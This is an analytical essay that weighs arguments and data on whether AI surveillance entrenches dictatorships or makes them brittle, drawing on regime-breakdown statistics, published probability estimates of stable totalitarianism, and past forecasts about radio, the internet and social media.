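# The open disagreements over whether AI makes dictatorships durable or brittle

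## What exactly is being forecast

An autocracy is a state whose rulers can keep power without winning free and fair elections. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy, classifies about half the world's countries as autocracies. A growing number of autocratic governments use digital tools, including artificial intelligence (AI), to watch and control their populations. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) describes how China's Communist Party gathers tax returns, bank statements, and criminal and medical records, and uses AI to search them for signs of dissent. Other AI tools sift text and images for material to censor.

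People who build or study AI systems disagree about whether they make autocracies more or less likely to fall. On the entrenchment view, AI lowers the chance that an autocracy falls, perhaps to near zero. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, took a form of this view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he warned of AI-assisted repression that would be "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow". On the brittleness view, AI makes an autocracy look stable while raising the chance that a shock brings it down. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), published a few months after Amodei's essay, takes this view and argues that AI can give a regime a false sense of stability while its opponents organize out of sight.

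In the brittleness view, a regime's weakness lies in what its ruler knows, so it can be brittle even if its citizens get nothing useful out of AI. This is different from the more optimistic idea that chatbots will subvert dictatorships because governments struggle to censor them. Some specialists don't take a side. In an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026), Jennifer Pan said that no new technology favors rulers or citizens in advance, and Molly Roberts expected a long game of cat and mouse.

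### What a feared ruler cannot find out

The more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can learn about what they think, a problem known as the dictator's dilemma. Fearful citizens publicly profess support they do not feel, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the idea to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone. People hide their wish for change as long as the opposition looks weak, so a government that seems unshakeable can lose its support after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size.

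A very small rise in people's willingness to protest can set off a mass protest. In a toy example, a hundred people all dislike the government. One will protest alone, another will join once she sees one person in the street, another once he sees two, and so on up to the last, who waits for ninety-nine. The first protester therefore brings out all hundred. But if the woman who was waiting for one protester waits for two instead, the first protester stays alone. The two populations feel almost exactly the same about their government, and a government that people fear could hardly learn from a poll which of the two it rules.

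### Leader, regime and permanence

Someone who predicts that AI will make dictatorships last may mean that leaders will stay in power longer, that regimes will survive longer, or that regimes will become permanent. Writers conflate these claims, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A regime is the ruling group and its rules for choosing leaders. It can outlive any one dictator. When assassins killed Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from his inner circle, replaced him, and the same group kept ruling in much the same way. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014), a study of autocracies since 1946, found that only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime. So a tool that protects a dictator from his own generals might lengthen his time in office but do little for the regime. One that smooths succession might help the regime last without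 keeping him in office much longer.

An autocratic regime can collapse without the country becoming democratic, so a forecast that AI will make regimes collapse is not a forecast of democracy. Iran has been an autocracy continuously since 1925, yet one regime fell there in 1979, when clerics replaced the Shah's monarchy. Estimates of how durable autocracies are also depend heavily on which events researchers count. Geddes and her coauthors calculated that using leadership changes as a proxy for regime changes understates the stability of autocracies by about 50%, and that counting only transitions to democracy overstates their survival by 100%.

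Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright estimate that the typical dictatorship ruled for around ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for nearly 25 years since, according to Democracy Digest. These figures measure how long regimes last, but they don't show how much of the increase the technology caused.

Permanence is a much stronger claim than durability, because AI could make dictatorships last far longer without making any of them permanent. The hazard rate is the chance that a regime still in power at the start of a year falls during it. At a steady 3% a year, a regime has about a 5% chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the rate to 1%, the average regime would last three times as long and the chance of lasting a century would rise to 37%, but the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be only about one in 23,000. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a regime would need to keep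 its rate near 0.07% a year through every war, recession and succession.

### Two estimates of permanent rule

Few people have estimated the probability of permanent totalitarianism. The best-known estimate is in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which Stephen Clare wrote in 2024 for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Totalitarianism here means an autocracy that enforces the population's complete subservience to the state, and "stable" means lasting many millennia or forever. Clare multiplied three guesses covering roughly the next century: a 25% chance that technology makes such entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that a leader or group then tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The product is about 0.3%, which is why the article describes the risk as below 1%.

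Clare acknowledges that the estimate is uncertain. Doubling each of the three guesses behind it would multiply it by eight, to 2.5%. David Althaus cited the article's estimate as about 1 in 30,000 in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, and 80,000 Hours says it revised the text after feedback. If that figure and the current one describe the same event, the estimate changed by a factor of about ninety. It is also somewhat unclear what the estimate covers. The article lists a single large country "lost" to permanent totalitarian rule as one possible route, but the last step of the calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which a regime content to oppress only its own population might not need. Althaus thought partial control was the likelier danger. He estimated a chance of perhaps more than 1% that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a sizable share of humanity's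 future and cause vast suffering with it.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last a thousand years or more. An earlier profile from 80,000 Hours described this as a 5% risk of "perpetual totalitarianism", which is a stronger claim than Caplan made. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. He was forecasting world government more than surveillance technology, and he did so well before present-day AI.

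Caplan's 5% and the 0.3% estimate are closer than they look. Caplan's figure covers the ten centuries in which his world government might emerge, so it comes to about 0.5% a century if spread evenly. Neither figure measures how likely AI is to add twenty or fifty years to the life of an ordinary dictatorship, which is the forecast most people need to judge.

*Extreme power concentration*, a newer 80,000 Hours profile by Rose Hadshar, addresses yet another event, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future, whether they start from a dictatorship, a democracy or a company. It considers the risk of this high enough to be very concerning.

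### The two arguments, step by step

The entrenchment argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Regimes fall when subjects rise up, when the people who carry out orders refuse, when a succession goes wrong, or when rivals abroad defeat them.
2. AI can find opponents before they organize, including opponents who have never said a word against the government.
3. AI can do the work of soldiers, police and officials, so their refusal no longer restrains the ruler.
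4. An AI system can go on pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler dies.
5. So the hazard rate falls, and in the extreme case it approaches zero.

Amodei's argument relies on AI detecting silent opponents and replacing human enforcers. Clare adds the point about succession. Hadshar stresses that strikes and uprisings lose their power once machines do the economic and military work. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright make a much milder claim, which concerns tools that already exist and does not imply permanent rule. They note that East Germany's secret police needed one spy for every 66 citizens, a force most dictatorships could never build, and that digital surveillance lets them do without one.

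The brittleness argument starts from the ruler's ignorance.

1. Fear makes citizens hide their views, and it makes officials hide bad news.
2. AI systems that learn from the resulting records learn what people pretend to think.
3. Real plotters are rare, so a system that searches a whole population must either flag many harmless people or miss real threats.
4. The ruler mistakes quiet for support and lets grievances pile up.
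5. When a shock shows people how many others share their discontent, the regime falls faster than anyone expected.

Anastasopoulos and Lian defend nearly all of this, and Kuran had supplied the first and last steps long before anyone applied AI to the problem. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) emphasizes the ruler's own beliefs. It argues, in a line quoted by MediaPost, that AI can undermine autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". Roberts told Truex about another mechanism, from the work of Purdue political scientist Eddie Yang. Censorship and self-censorship keep sensitive speech out of the data used to train the censor's AI. In a crisis, large numbers of people suddenly say such things, and the AI fails to recognize them as sensitive.

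The two sides agree on a good deal. Anastasopoulos and Lian grant that AI makes repression cheaper and faster, at least in the short run, and that it works well when the police already have a suspect. The two sides disagree on a handful of cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's overall conclusion.

One disagreement is over what a machine can learn about people who keep quiet. Amodei thinks a powerful enough AI might list everyone who disagrees with the government, even if nothing they say or do makes it explicit. Anastasopoulos and Lian think the data is unreliable from the start because fear leads people to hide their views. The answer depends largely on passive behavioral data, the records people leave without meaning to say anything, such as their location, payments, contacts and camera images. A person can fake enthusiasm at a rally more easily than a year of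 phone locations. A related question is whether better models reduce the errors of mass surveillance or only trade one kind for another. Anastasopoulos and Lian hold that no amount of computing power removes the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats.

Another question is whose cooperation a ruler still needs. The brittleness argument is about knowledge, and much of it would no longer matter if rulers could stay in power without accurate information. A misinformed ruler with an obedient army of machines might survive an uprising that would topple one with an army of conscripts. The strongest form of the entrenchment view requires an autocracy to develop AI that good while censoring the information its own researchers use, and whether it can do so is also disputed.

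All of these depend on which AI people have in mind. Most of the evidence for brittleness comes from systems already in use. Amodei is writing about something close to transformative AI, which could do most work that now needs people, including soldiers, officials and analysts. Both sides could be right if they are describing different decades.

### Why calm years settle so little

Suppose Regime A has a 3% chance of falling every year, whatever happens. Regime B is brittle, with a 1% chance of falling in a calm year and a 25% chance in a shock year. One year in ten is a shock year. Regime C, which AI has entrenched, has a 1% chance of falling in any year, calm or shock. The table gives the chance that each regime is still in power.

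| Regime | Yearly chance of falling | After nine calm years | After the shock year that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 3% always | 76% | 74% |
| B, brittle | 1% calm, 25% shock | 91% | 69% |
| C, entrenched | 1% always | 91% | 90% |

For nine years B looks much safer than A, but over the full decade B is more likely to fall. The comparison between B and C matters more for the dispute. They are identical in calm years, so evidence from calm years cannot distinguish the two views, however many years or countries it covers. Calm stretches are also common. If shocks arrive at random with a one-in-ten chance each year, about 39% of nine-year periods contain none.

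A lack of protest does little to show whether a dictatorship is durable or brittle. Both views predict fewer protests, either because people have lost the means to resist or because they are waiting for an opportunity. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright found that digital repression lowers the risk of protest, but its link to longer-lasting dictatorship was small and statistically insignificant.

In a shock year, a regime's collapse is much stronger evidence than its survival. Collapse is 25 times as likely for B as for C, while survival is only about 1.3 times as likely for C as for B. Surviving one shock is therefore weak evidence that a regime is entrenched rather than brittle, and it would take nine survived shocks to build odds of ten to one.

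If Kuran is right that trivial events can set off a revolution, an analyst can always find a "shock" just before a collapse and call every year without a collapse calm, which makes the brittleness view impossible to disprove. Forecasters therefore have to define shocks beforehand and independently of the outcome, using events such as a deep recession, a lost war, or the death of a ruler. A testable version of the entrenchment claim would be that, over the next fifteen years, autocracies that rely heavily on AI surveillance will fall less often in years with such shocks than similar autocracies that do not. The brittleness view predicts that they will fall more often.

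## How often dictatorships end, and who ends them

Forecasting whether AI will change how long dictatorships last requires knowing how often they fell before AI could have made much difference. Geddes and colleagues' data set provides that baseline. It covers 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010 in countries of more than a million people, with 4,587 entries, one for each year a country was under autocratic rule. Geddes and colleagues count a regime as ended when an opponent wins an election and takes office, when a government that follows different rules replaces it by force, or when the rulers themselves change who may lead.

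By the end of 2010, 57 of the 280 regimes were still in power, according to *all_gwf_periods*, the documentation for a public copy of the data. The other 223 had ended, a hazard rate of about 4.9% a year. (Geddes and her coauthors mention 54 surviving dictatorships, which gives the same rate after rounding.) At a steady 4.9%, half of all regimes would end within about 14 years, which matches the median lifespan the researchers report.

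The rate at which dictatorships fall depends heavily on who rules. Military regimes, in which officers govern collectively, fell at about 13% a year and monarchies at about 2%. Over ten years, a military regime therefore had a 75% chance of falling and a monarchy 18%. Dominant-party dictatorships typically lasted more than twenty years, which implies a rate of roughly 3% a year. China, the country that writers on AI surveillance discuss most, is one of these. At that rate, a regime has a 63% chance of lasting another fifteen years with no help from AI, so the Communist Party's survival until the early 2040s would be only weak evidence that AI entrenches dictatorships.

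The mix of regimes has also changed. Military regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10% by 2014, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. If a tenth of the world's autocracies moved from a 13% rate to a 3% rate, the average would drop by one percentage point without any type becoming more durable. This shift is probably part of the reason dictatorships have lasted longer since 2000. It also means that 4.9% is likely too high for a forecast that starts now. If a typical regime lasts nearly 25 years, about 3% or 4% is a better starting point.

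### When the leader goes and the regime stays

Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, but that figure is an average across very different kinds of dictatorship. In monarchies, about 5% of leaders lost power each year, more than twice the rate at which the monarchies themselves fell. In military regimes, 16% to 20% of leaders lost power each year, and 13% of the regimes fell. The two rates were nearly equal in personalist dictatorships, where one man controls policy and appointments and little of the regime exists apart from him.

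A tool that protects a ruler from his rivals should therefore help personalist dictatorships most, because they depend most on the ruler himself. Personalist dictators also have the strongest reasons to want such a tool. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of them faced exile, prison or death after losing office, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party dictatorships. More than 80% of personalist regimes ended through some kind of force, whereas military regimes more often ended through negotiation or elections. If AI makes rulers harder to remove by force, the effect should appear first in personalist regimes, whose share of the world's autocracies grew steadily over the period.

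### Who does the removing

The best-known count of how dictators lose power is in Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*. He identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 whose fate he could establish, regime insiders removed 205, or 68%. The table shows his figures alongside how the 223 regimes ended.

| How power was lost | Regimes that ended, 1946–2010 | Leaders forced out, 1946–2008 |
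|---|---|---|
| Coup | 77 (35%) | 205 (68%) |
| Popular uprising | 38 (17%) | 32 (11%) |
| Election won by an opponent | 59 (26%) | left out |
| Public pressure to democratize | no such category | 30 (10%) |
| Insurgents or civil war | 17 (8%) | no such category |
| Assassination | no such category | 20 (7%) |
| Foreign intervention | under "other" | 16 (5%) |
| Other | 32 (14%) | none |

The 35% and 68% figures differ for several reasons. Svolik leaves out natural deaths, elections, party votes and hereditary successions, so his 68% is a share of forced exits only. He also calls any removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. Leonid Brezhnev's ouster of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 therefore counts, even though the Soviet regime lasted another 27 years. Insiders removed most of the rulers who lost office by force in those decades, but most dictatorships ended in some other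 way.

The regime counts also roughly show how much AI would have to prevent. Uprisings ended 38 regimes in 4,587 years of rule. Surveillance that stopped all of them and changed nothing else would have cut the yearly rate at which regimes ended from 4.9% to 4.0%. Stopping every coup as well would have cut it to 2.4%. Regimes that also beat every insurgency and never lost an election would still have ended at a rate of about 0.7% a year, ten times the rate that would give a regime an even chance of lasting a thousand years. QoG's *Regime Failure*, a codebook entry for the same data, lists the remaining causes as foreign invasion, the collapse of the state, and insiders or a new leader rewriting the rules.

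The causes counted separately in this arithmetic affect one another. Fear of a crowd can push a ruler into holding an election or his generals into a coup, so perfect protection against uprisings might be worth more than 0.9 points. It might also be worth less, because a regime that escapes an uprising this year may fall to a coup the next.

Romania in 1989 shows how much the categories overlap. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government called a rally in Bucharest so he could condemn riots in another town, but the crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him. He offered higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the streets, but as protests spread the army refused to go on using force. He was under arrest within three days of the rally. Svolik rightly treats this as a case of the masses bringing down a dictator, but the soldiers' refusal decided the outcome.

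### Coups fell, then came back

Svolik's 68% covers more than sixty years, during which the pattern changed a great deal. *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2014) extends his data to 2012 and counts every way autocrats left office, including death and elections. Coups accounted for about half of exits in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than 10% in the decade to 2012. Revolts, meaning mass protests, uprisings, strikes or riots, rose from 4% of exits to 12% after the Cold War.

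The two researchers attribute the decline in coups mainly to the end of the Cold War. Afterwards, there were fewer military regimes, where coups had been the normal way to change leaders, and Western governments began suspending aid to countries whose soldiers overthrew elected governments. Neither explanation involves surveillance, and the decline was well under way before any government had modern AI, so it can't be evidence that AI protects rulers from their own officers.

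Part of the rise in revolts as a share of exits also comes from the decline in coups. Suppose that of every hundred exits, fifty were coups and four were revolts. If coups fell to a tenth of exits while the number of other exits, including revolts, stayed the same, revolts would rise to about 7% of the total. The decline in coups therefore doesn't fully explain the rise to 12%. Revolts reached a quarter of exits from 2010 to 2012, but much of that increase came from the Arab Spring, which brought down the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen. Revolts and coups together still account for less than a quarter of recent exits. Most autocrats in the period died in office, left through elections or term limits, or lost a civil war.

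Coups have since returned. Soldiers seized power in Mali in 2020, in Myanmar, Guinea and Sudan in 2021, twice in Burkina Faso in 2022, and in Niger and Gabon in 2023. Several of these coups, including those in Myanmar and Niger, overthrew elected governments, so they are better evidence that new democracies are fragile than that established dictators are in danger. Gabon is clearer evidence of the danger to dictators, because officers there removed Ali Bongo, whose family had ruled since 1967. Autocrats have also fallen in other ways. Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh in August 2024 after student-led protests, and insurgents drove Bashar al-Assad out of Syria that December.

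A forecast in 2012 that coups were dying out would have been wrong within a decade, and a much longer record suggests that such reversals are normal. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* covers more than 2,000 regimes, including democracies, from 1789 to 2016, and finds that the frequency and form of breakdowns have moved in cycles. The two most common ways for a regime to end were coups and change guided by the incumbents themselves. Ten or fifteen quiet years in the age of AI would fit easily within one of those cycles.

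### More revolts, and more failed ones

Revolts came to account for a larger share of autocrats' exits even as protest movements became less likely to win. The Nonviolent Action Lab, a research group at Harvard, reports that opponents have defeated about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010. Both trends can occur together if there are more movements. For example, ten movements with a 50% success rate bring down five rulers, while thirty with a 20% success rate bring down six.

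Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at the Lab, has put the success rate of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 at under 34%, which implies that about two-thirds failed rather than nine-tenths. The figures probably differ because a nonviolent revolution can succeed by removing a ruler, while a movement demanding democracy fails if another autocrat takes over. Egypt's protesters forced Hosni Mubarak out in 2011, but the army was back in charge two years later.

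Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that between 1946 and 2012, democracy followed in 45% of the cases where a revolt removed an autocrat. If 34% of movements remove the ruler and 45% of those removals lead to democracy, about 15% of movements end in democracy and 85% do not, which is close to the Lab's 90%. This calculation shows only that both rates could be right, because the 45% comes mostly from an earlier period and the two success rates may cover different movements and end in different years. The 34% figure is more relevant to whether AI keeps regimes in power, since a regime replaced by another dictatorship has still fallen.

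Digital repression spread during the same years as these defeats, but much else changed after 2010 that could also explain them. Rulers had watched the Arab Spring and could learn from it. Protest became easier to start, partly through social media, which may have brought out large crowds behind movements with little organization. Expected unrest may also lead to digital repression, since it gives a government more reason to buy surveillance equipment.

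Success rates can also mislead as a measure of how well surveillance works. If the police use AI to break up weak movements before they reach the streets, those movements are never counted. The remaining ones should be stronger than average, so the measured success rate could rise even as the regime becomes safer. A better test would compare autocracies that use a lot of digital surveillance with similar ones that use little, over the same years, and count the protests that never formed as well as those that failed. If movements lost just as often where the police had few digital tools, the technology would be a poor explanation for the global decline.

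### Rulers who brought themselves down

In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined every democratization since 1800 and found that in more than two-thirds of them, incumbents trying to keep power made mistakes that weakened their hold on it. Theories in which rulers deliberately choose to share or surrender power may help explain up to about a third of cases.

The mistakes varied. Louis-Philippe of France underestimated his opponents and neither compromised nor cracked down until it was too late. Augusto Pinochet overestimated his popularity in Chile and lost a vote he had called. Leopoldo Galtieri took Argentina into a war it lost. Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions to strengthen the Soviet system, but they undermined it.

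Treisman's finding seems to support the brittleness view, because Louis-Philippe and Pinochet misjudged what their subjects thought, which is the kind of error the dictator's dilemma should produce. But it could also support the entrenchment view. If ignorance has ended so many dictatorships, an AI that gave rulers accurate information would remove one of the main ways they fall. The finding makes the dispute over what AI can learn about silent citizens more important, but it doesn't settle which side is right.

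Both sides can draw only limited conclusions from the study. It covers only democratizations, while more than half of the autocratic breakdowns since 1946 led to another autocracy. It also includes only regimes that fell. Dictators who survived presumably made mistakes too, and without knowing how many, nobody can say how much a mistake raises a regime's yearly risk of falling.

The finding counts most against the claim that AI could bring that risk close to zero. Better surveillance of Argentines would not have shown Galtieri that he would lose a war with Britain, and Gorbachev misjudged what his reforms would set off. Treisman found that many of the mistakes involved hubris, and an overconfident ruler can ignore an accurate warning from an AI as easily as one from a minister.

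## How earlier predictions about communication technology turned out

People argued about whether lies weaken a dictatorship long before AI existed. In *Power* (1938), the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that dictators rely on organized lying, which cuts their followers off from reality and puts them at a disadvantage against people who know the facts. He saw no reason to expect Hitler to last longer than earlier tyrants. George Orwell, in his *Review of Russell's Power* (1939), replied that a ruling caste might use radio and state-controlled education to deceive its followers without deceiving itself.

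Foreign armies brought down Hitler's regime six years after the review, so its fall didn't show who was right about lying. The same disagreement is part of the current dispute over AI. Those who think AI makes dictatorships brittle argue that a ruler who lies to everyone below him can't expect them to tell him the truth.

### From radio to the microchip

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945), Orwell noted that people had once expected radio to promote understanding between nations, but it had ended up insulating them from one another. He also proposed as a general rule that despotism tends to flourish when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Because the atomic bomb was extremely expensive, he thought the world might be heading for an epoch as "horribly stable" as the slave empires of antiquity.

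Orwell's *1984* (1949) imagined televisions that watch their viewers. A forbidden book within the novel explains how the Party stays in power. This explanation is part of the fiction, though people often treat it as Orwell's own forecast. The book lists four ways a ruling group can fall: conquest, mass revolt, the rise of a strong and discontented middle group, and loss of the will to govern. The Party cares little what the poorest 85% of the population think and watches its own members most closely. This fits Svolik's later finding that insiders removed most of the dictators who were forced out.

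By the end of the Cold War, the best-known forecasts were optimistic. In a London lecture on 13 June 1989, Ronald Reagan predicted that "the David of the microchip" would defeat "the Goliath of totalitarianism" (Fred Turner, *Machine Politics*, 2019; date from the broadcast archive entry *Ronald Reagan speech at Guildhall in London*, 1989). Chinese troops had crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square nine days earlier. Reagan also spoke in support of the Chinese students, warning that the spirit of democracy, once loose, cannot be bottled up again (*Former President Reagan speech supporting Chinese protests*, 1989).

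The Berlin Wall fell five months later, and the Soviet Union was gone by the end of 1991. China's Communist Party is still in power. Even in Europe, the microchip probably had little to do with the collapse, because few households in the Soviet bloc had a computer and the public had no internet.

### The internet and social media

In March 2000, Bill Clinton said in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (2000) that China's attempt to police the internet was "sort of like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall". He was urging Congress to normalize trade with China, which was about to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). He said the number of internet addresses in China had grown from 2 million to 9 million in a year and would pass 20 million by the end of 2000. He was right that the internet would spread in China, which now has more than a billion users, but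 wrong that the government couldn't control it.

Clinton was more careful about politics, saying that WTO membership would not create a free society overnight or guarantee political reform. A trade-law blog post, *What Did Bill Clinton Say about China's WTO Entry?* (2020), argues that people quote him selectively, but concedes that he "got the internet thing wrong". His hopes for reform also rested on employment. State firms had housed, schooled and employed almost everyone, and he expected the government to lose a means of control as people left those firms for private companies.

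Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet, made one of the few forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong quickly. In June 2009, he called Iran's ongoing mass protests the first revolution that social media had transformed, but the government suppressed them. His essay *The Political Power of Social Media*, which appeared shortly before Egypt's uprising in 2011, was more cautious. It argued that social media mainly strengthen civil society, and that the political effects take years or decades.

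The political scientist Larry Diamond popularized "liberation technology" as a phrase for the optimistic view in a 2010 *Journal of Democracy* article, *Liberation Technology*. He used it for digital tools that can expand freedom. He also described how governments filter the internet and track dissidents, and he thought political organization and strategy would help decide who won, but readers remembered the phrase better than these qualifications. In January 2019 the same journal published Ronald Deibert's argument that social media are compatible in some ways with authoritarianism, as Christopher Walker notes in *The Era of Manipulation*.

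In *The Net Delusion* (2011), Evgeny Morozov expected dictators to use the internet for surveillance and propaganda, and their subjects to use it largely for entertainment. His view seemed doubtful at first, because Tunisia's president fled the country the month the book came out. It looked far more accurate a few years later, when Egypt was back under military rule.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought AI into the argument in a 2018 essay, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*. Twentieth-century dictatorships had suffered from trying to concentrate all information and power in one place, and Harari argued that machine learning might make this concentration a decisive advantage. Henry Farrell disagreed in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), arguing that officials whose careers depend on the data will keep falsifying it. Farrell acknowledged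 that an earlier article on his side of the argument, written with Newman and Wallace, offered "plausibility claims", and Harari's essay had no better evidence.

### The scorecard

The table leaves out *1984* because it is a novel. It splits Clinton's forecast and Shirky's forecast in two because each man made a narrow claim and a broad one.

| Who | When | Mechanism claimed | Time horizon | What happened | Verdict |
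|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orwell | 1945 | Costly weapons make a few great powers unconquerable and their subjects unable to revolt | None | The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 | Too vague to score, since he wrote only that it "may" happen |
| Reagan | 1989 | Communications technology escapes state control | None | Communism fell in Europe within about two years, but not in China | Half right on the outcome, with little evidence for the mechanism |
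| Clinton, on censorship | 2000 | The internet is too slippery to control | None | China censors it effectively for most users | Wrong |
| Clinton, on politics | 2000 | Private enterprise and information lead people to demand a say | "Over time" | The Communist Party still rules | Too vague to score, and wrong so far |
| Shirky, on Iran | 2009 | Social media turn protest into revolution | Immediate | The regime survived | Wrong |
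| Diamond | 2010 | Digital tools help citizens organize and expose abuses | None | Both citizens and governments used them | Too vague to score |
| Shirky, in general | 2011 | Social media build up civil society | Years to decades | Few lasting gains for democracy so far | Unresolved, and not going well |
| Morozov | 2011 | Regimes turn the internet to their own use | None | Many did | Right on the mechanism, but he made no forecast of how long regimes would last |
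| Harari | 2018 | AI makes centralized information an advantage | "The 21st century" | No clear advantage yet | Too early and too vague to score |

Of the forecasts in the table, only Clinton's remark on censorship and Shirky's on Iran can be clearly judged, and both were wrong. Two failures don't show that optimists are always wrong, and nobody can calculate a fair success rate from these forecasts, because some are famous for turning out badly. Vague forecasts are also harder to discredit. Clinton's joke about Jell-O has hurt his reputation more than his broader hope for reform has, largely because it was specific enough to check.

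### What researchers found when they measured

Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden couldn't, because the signal didn't reach the Elbe valley. Kern and Hainmueller used this largely accidental difference as a natural experiment in *Opium for the Masses* (2009), analyzing formerly secret surveys that an East German institute carried out in late 1988 and early 1989. Watching Western television made people more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its regime, apparently because they watched it mainly for entertainment.

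Fear could have distorted the answers, since these were surveys in a police state. But people in areas without Western television also applied for exit visas at higher rates, and the risk of applying made insincere applications unlikely. A bigger problem with treating the findings as evidence of durability is that the regime collapsed within a year of the surveys, despite any support television had added. Kern also found in a later study that the protests of 1989 spread no faster where people could watch Western broadcasts.

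Mobile phones in Africa look more like a threat to governments. Manacorda and Tesei (2020), who took the title *Liberation Technology* from Diamond's phrase, divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometers across and compared phone coverage with recorded protests from 1998 to 2012. Phone companies may expand first into places already prone to protest, which would make the effect of phones look larger than it is. To account for this, they also used lightning, which damages equipment and slows the spread of coverage but has no obvious link to politics.

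They found that phones increased protest only when the economy was doing badly. They estimated that when growth fell by four percentage points, protests rose by about a tenth to a fifth more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. This pattern resembles the brittle regime described earlier, which looks safe until a shock arrives. But they counted protests, not fallen governments, and included democracies as well as dictatorships.

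Chen and Yang tested Clinton's assumption that people would use a free internet if they could get it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), they followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing censorship. Nearly half of the students given access never used it, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

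Some of the students also received newsletters and small rewards for answering quizzes about foreign news. They kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped, and became better informed, less trusting of the government and more pessimistic about China's economy. But they passed on little of what they learned to their roommates. The experiment suggests that censorship in China depends partly on people not knowing what they are missing, so an event that made many of them curious at once could weaken it quickly. Still, these were students at elite universities, and a change in attitudes doesn't necessarily lead to protest.

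Rød and Weidmann's *Empowering Activists or Autocrats?* (2015) covered the world's autocracies from 1993 to 2010. Regimes that tried hardest to suppress independent public debate were more likely to expand the internet, whereas they should have been the slowest to adopt it if rulers had feared it. The study found no effect of internet use on movement toward democracy.

An average effect near zero could hide two large effects that cancel out. Weidmann and Rød's later book, *The Internet and Political Protest in Autocracies* (2019), found some evidence of this. Protests were less likely to begin in autocracies' better-connected cities, but once they began, the internet helped them last and spread.

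These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Western television affected how content people were, phones affected whether they protested, and Rød and Weidmann looked at whether institutions became more democratic. The same technology could keep people entertained in good years, help them organize in bad ones, and have no consistent effect on who governs afterward. None of the four studies directly measured the technology's effect on a regime's yearly chance of falling, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

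### Why the forecasts went wrong

Clinton assumed that the Chinese government would lose control as people moved from state firms to private ones. Instead, the government made private companies responsible for censorship. Pan told Truex that the government sets the standard for what people may not publish and companies must comply, a system that now also covers AI models. Iran's government adapted quickly too. After the 2009 protests, it posted photographs of demonstrators online and asked the public to identify them.

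Pessimists can make the same mistake by treating citizens as passive. Roberts pointed out that people learn what a government is watching and change their behavior, which gives the government a reason to watch more. Forecasts about a new technology tend to describe its first few years, when only one side has learned to use it.

Early successes also misled people. The Arab Spring brought down four rulers in about a year, but none of their countries is a democracy today. The four cases were also weaker evidence of social media's power than they seemed, because revolutions spread. Egyptians had watched Tunisians succeed, and Libyans had watched both, so the cases were closer to one event than to four independent tests of the technology. The same problem applies to the communist governments that fell one after another in 1989, and it would apply to a wave of failed uprisings.

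The missing dates matter because most dictatorships eventually fall anyway. At the postwar rate of 4.9% a year, nine in ten would fall within 46 years even if technology had no effect. Someone who predicted in 1989 that microchips would bring down dictatorships, without saying which ones or when, could expect to claim most of them as successes by 2035. At the same rate, about 53% of the dictatorships that existed in 2000 would have fallen by 2015, so a forecaster in 2000 would have had to predict clearly more than that to say anything about the internet's effect.

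### How far AI resembles social media

Pan and Roberts expect AI to follow the same mixed pattern. In their 2026 interview with Truex, Pan said social media helped people coordinate but didn't lead to democratization. She thought its deeper effect was to make information easy to produce, which scattered audiences. AI pushes the effort required toward zero, but people have no more attention to give. She was also unsure that AI would save censors any work, since the same models that sort information also produce more of it to sort.

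Roberts thought AI could make surveillance more efficient, but that activists could also use it to search millions of government documents for evidence of corruption. That job once required an organization, which the state could close down.

Social media multiplied the number of people who could publish, but AI may make information easier to control by leading everyone to get their answers from a few models. Roberts compared this to the era when television had only a handful of channels. China can block ChatGPT and control the domestic models that most people use instead. Pan once asked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about visiting a section of the Great Wall, and it deleted the whole conversation when Mao Zedong came up. But many Chinese companies let anyone download their models and retrain them to remove some of the political restrictions.

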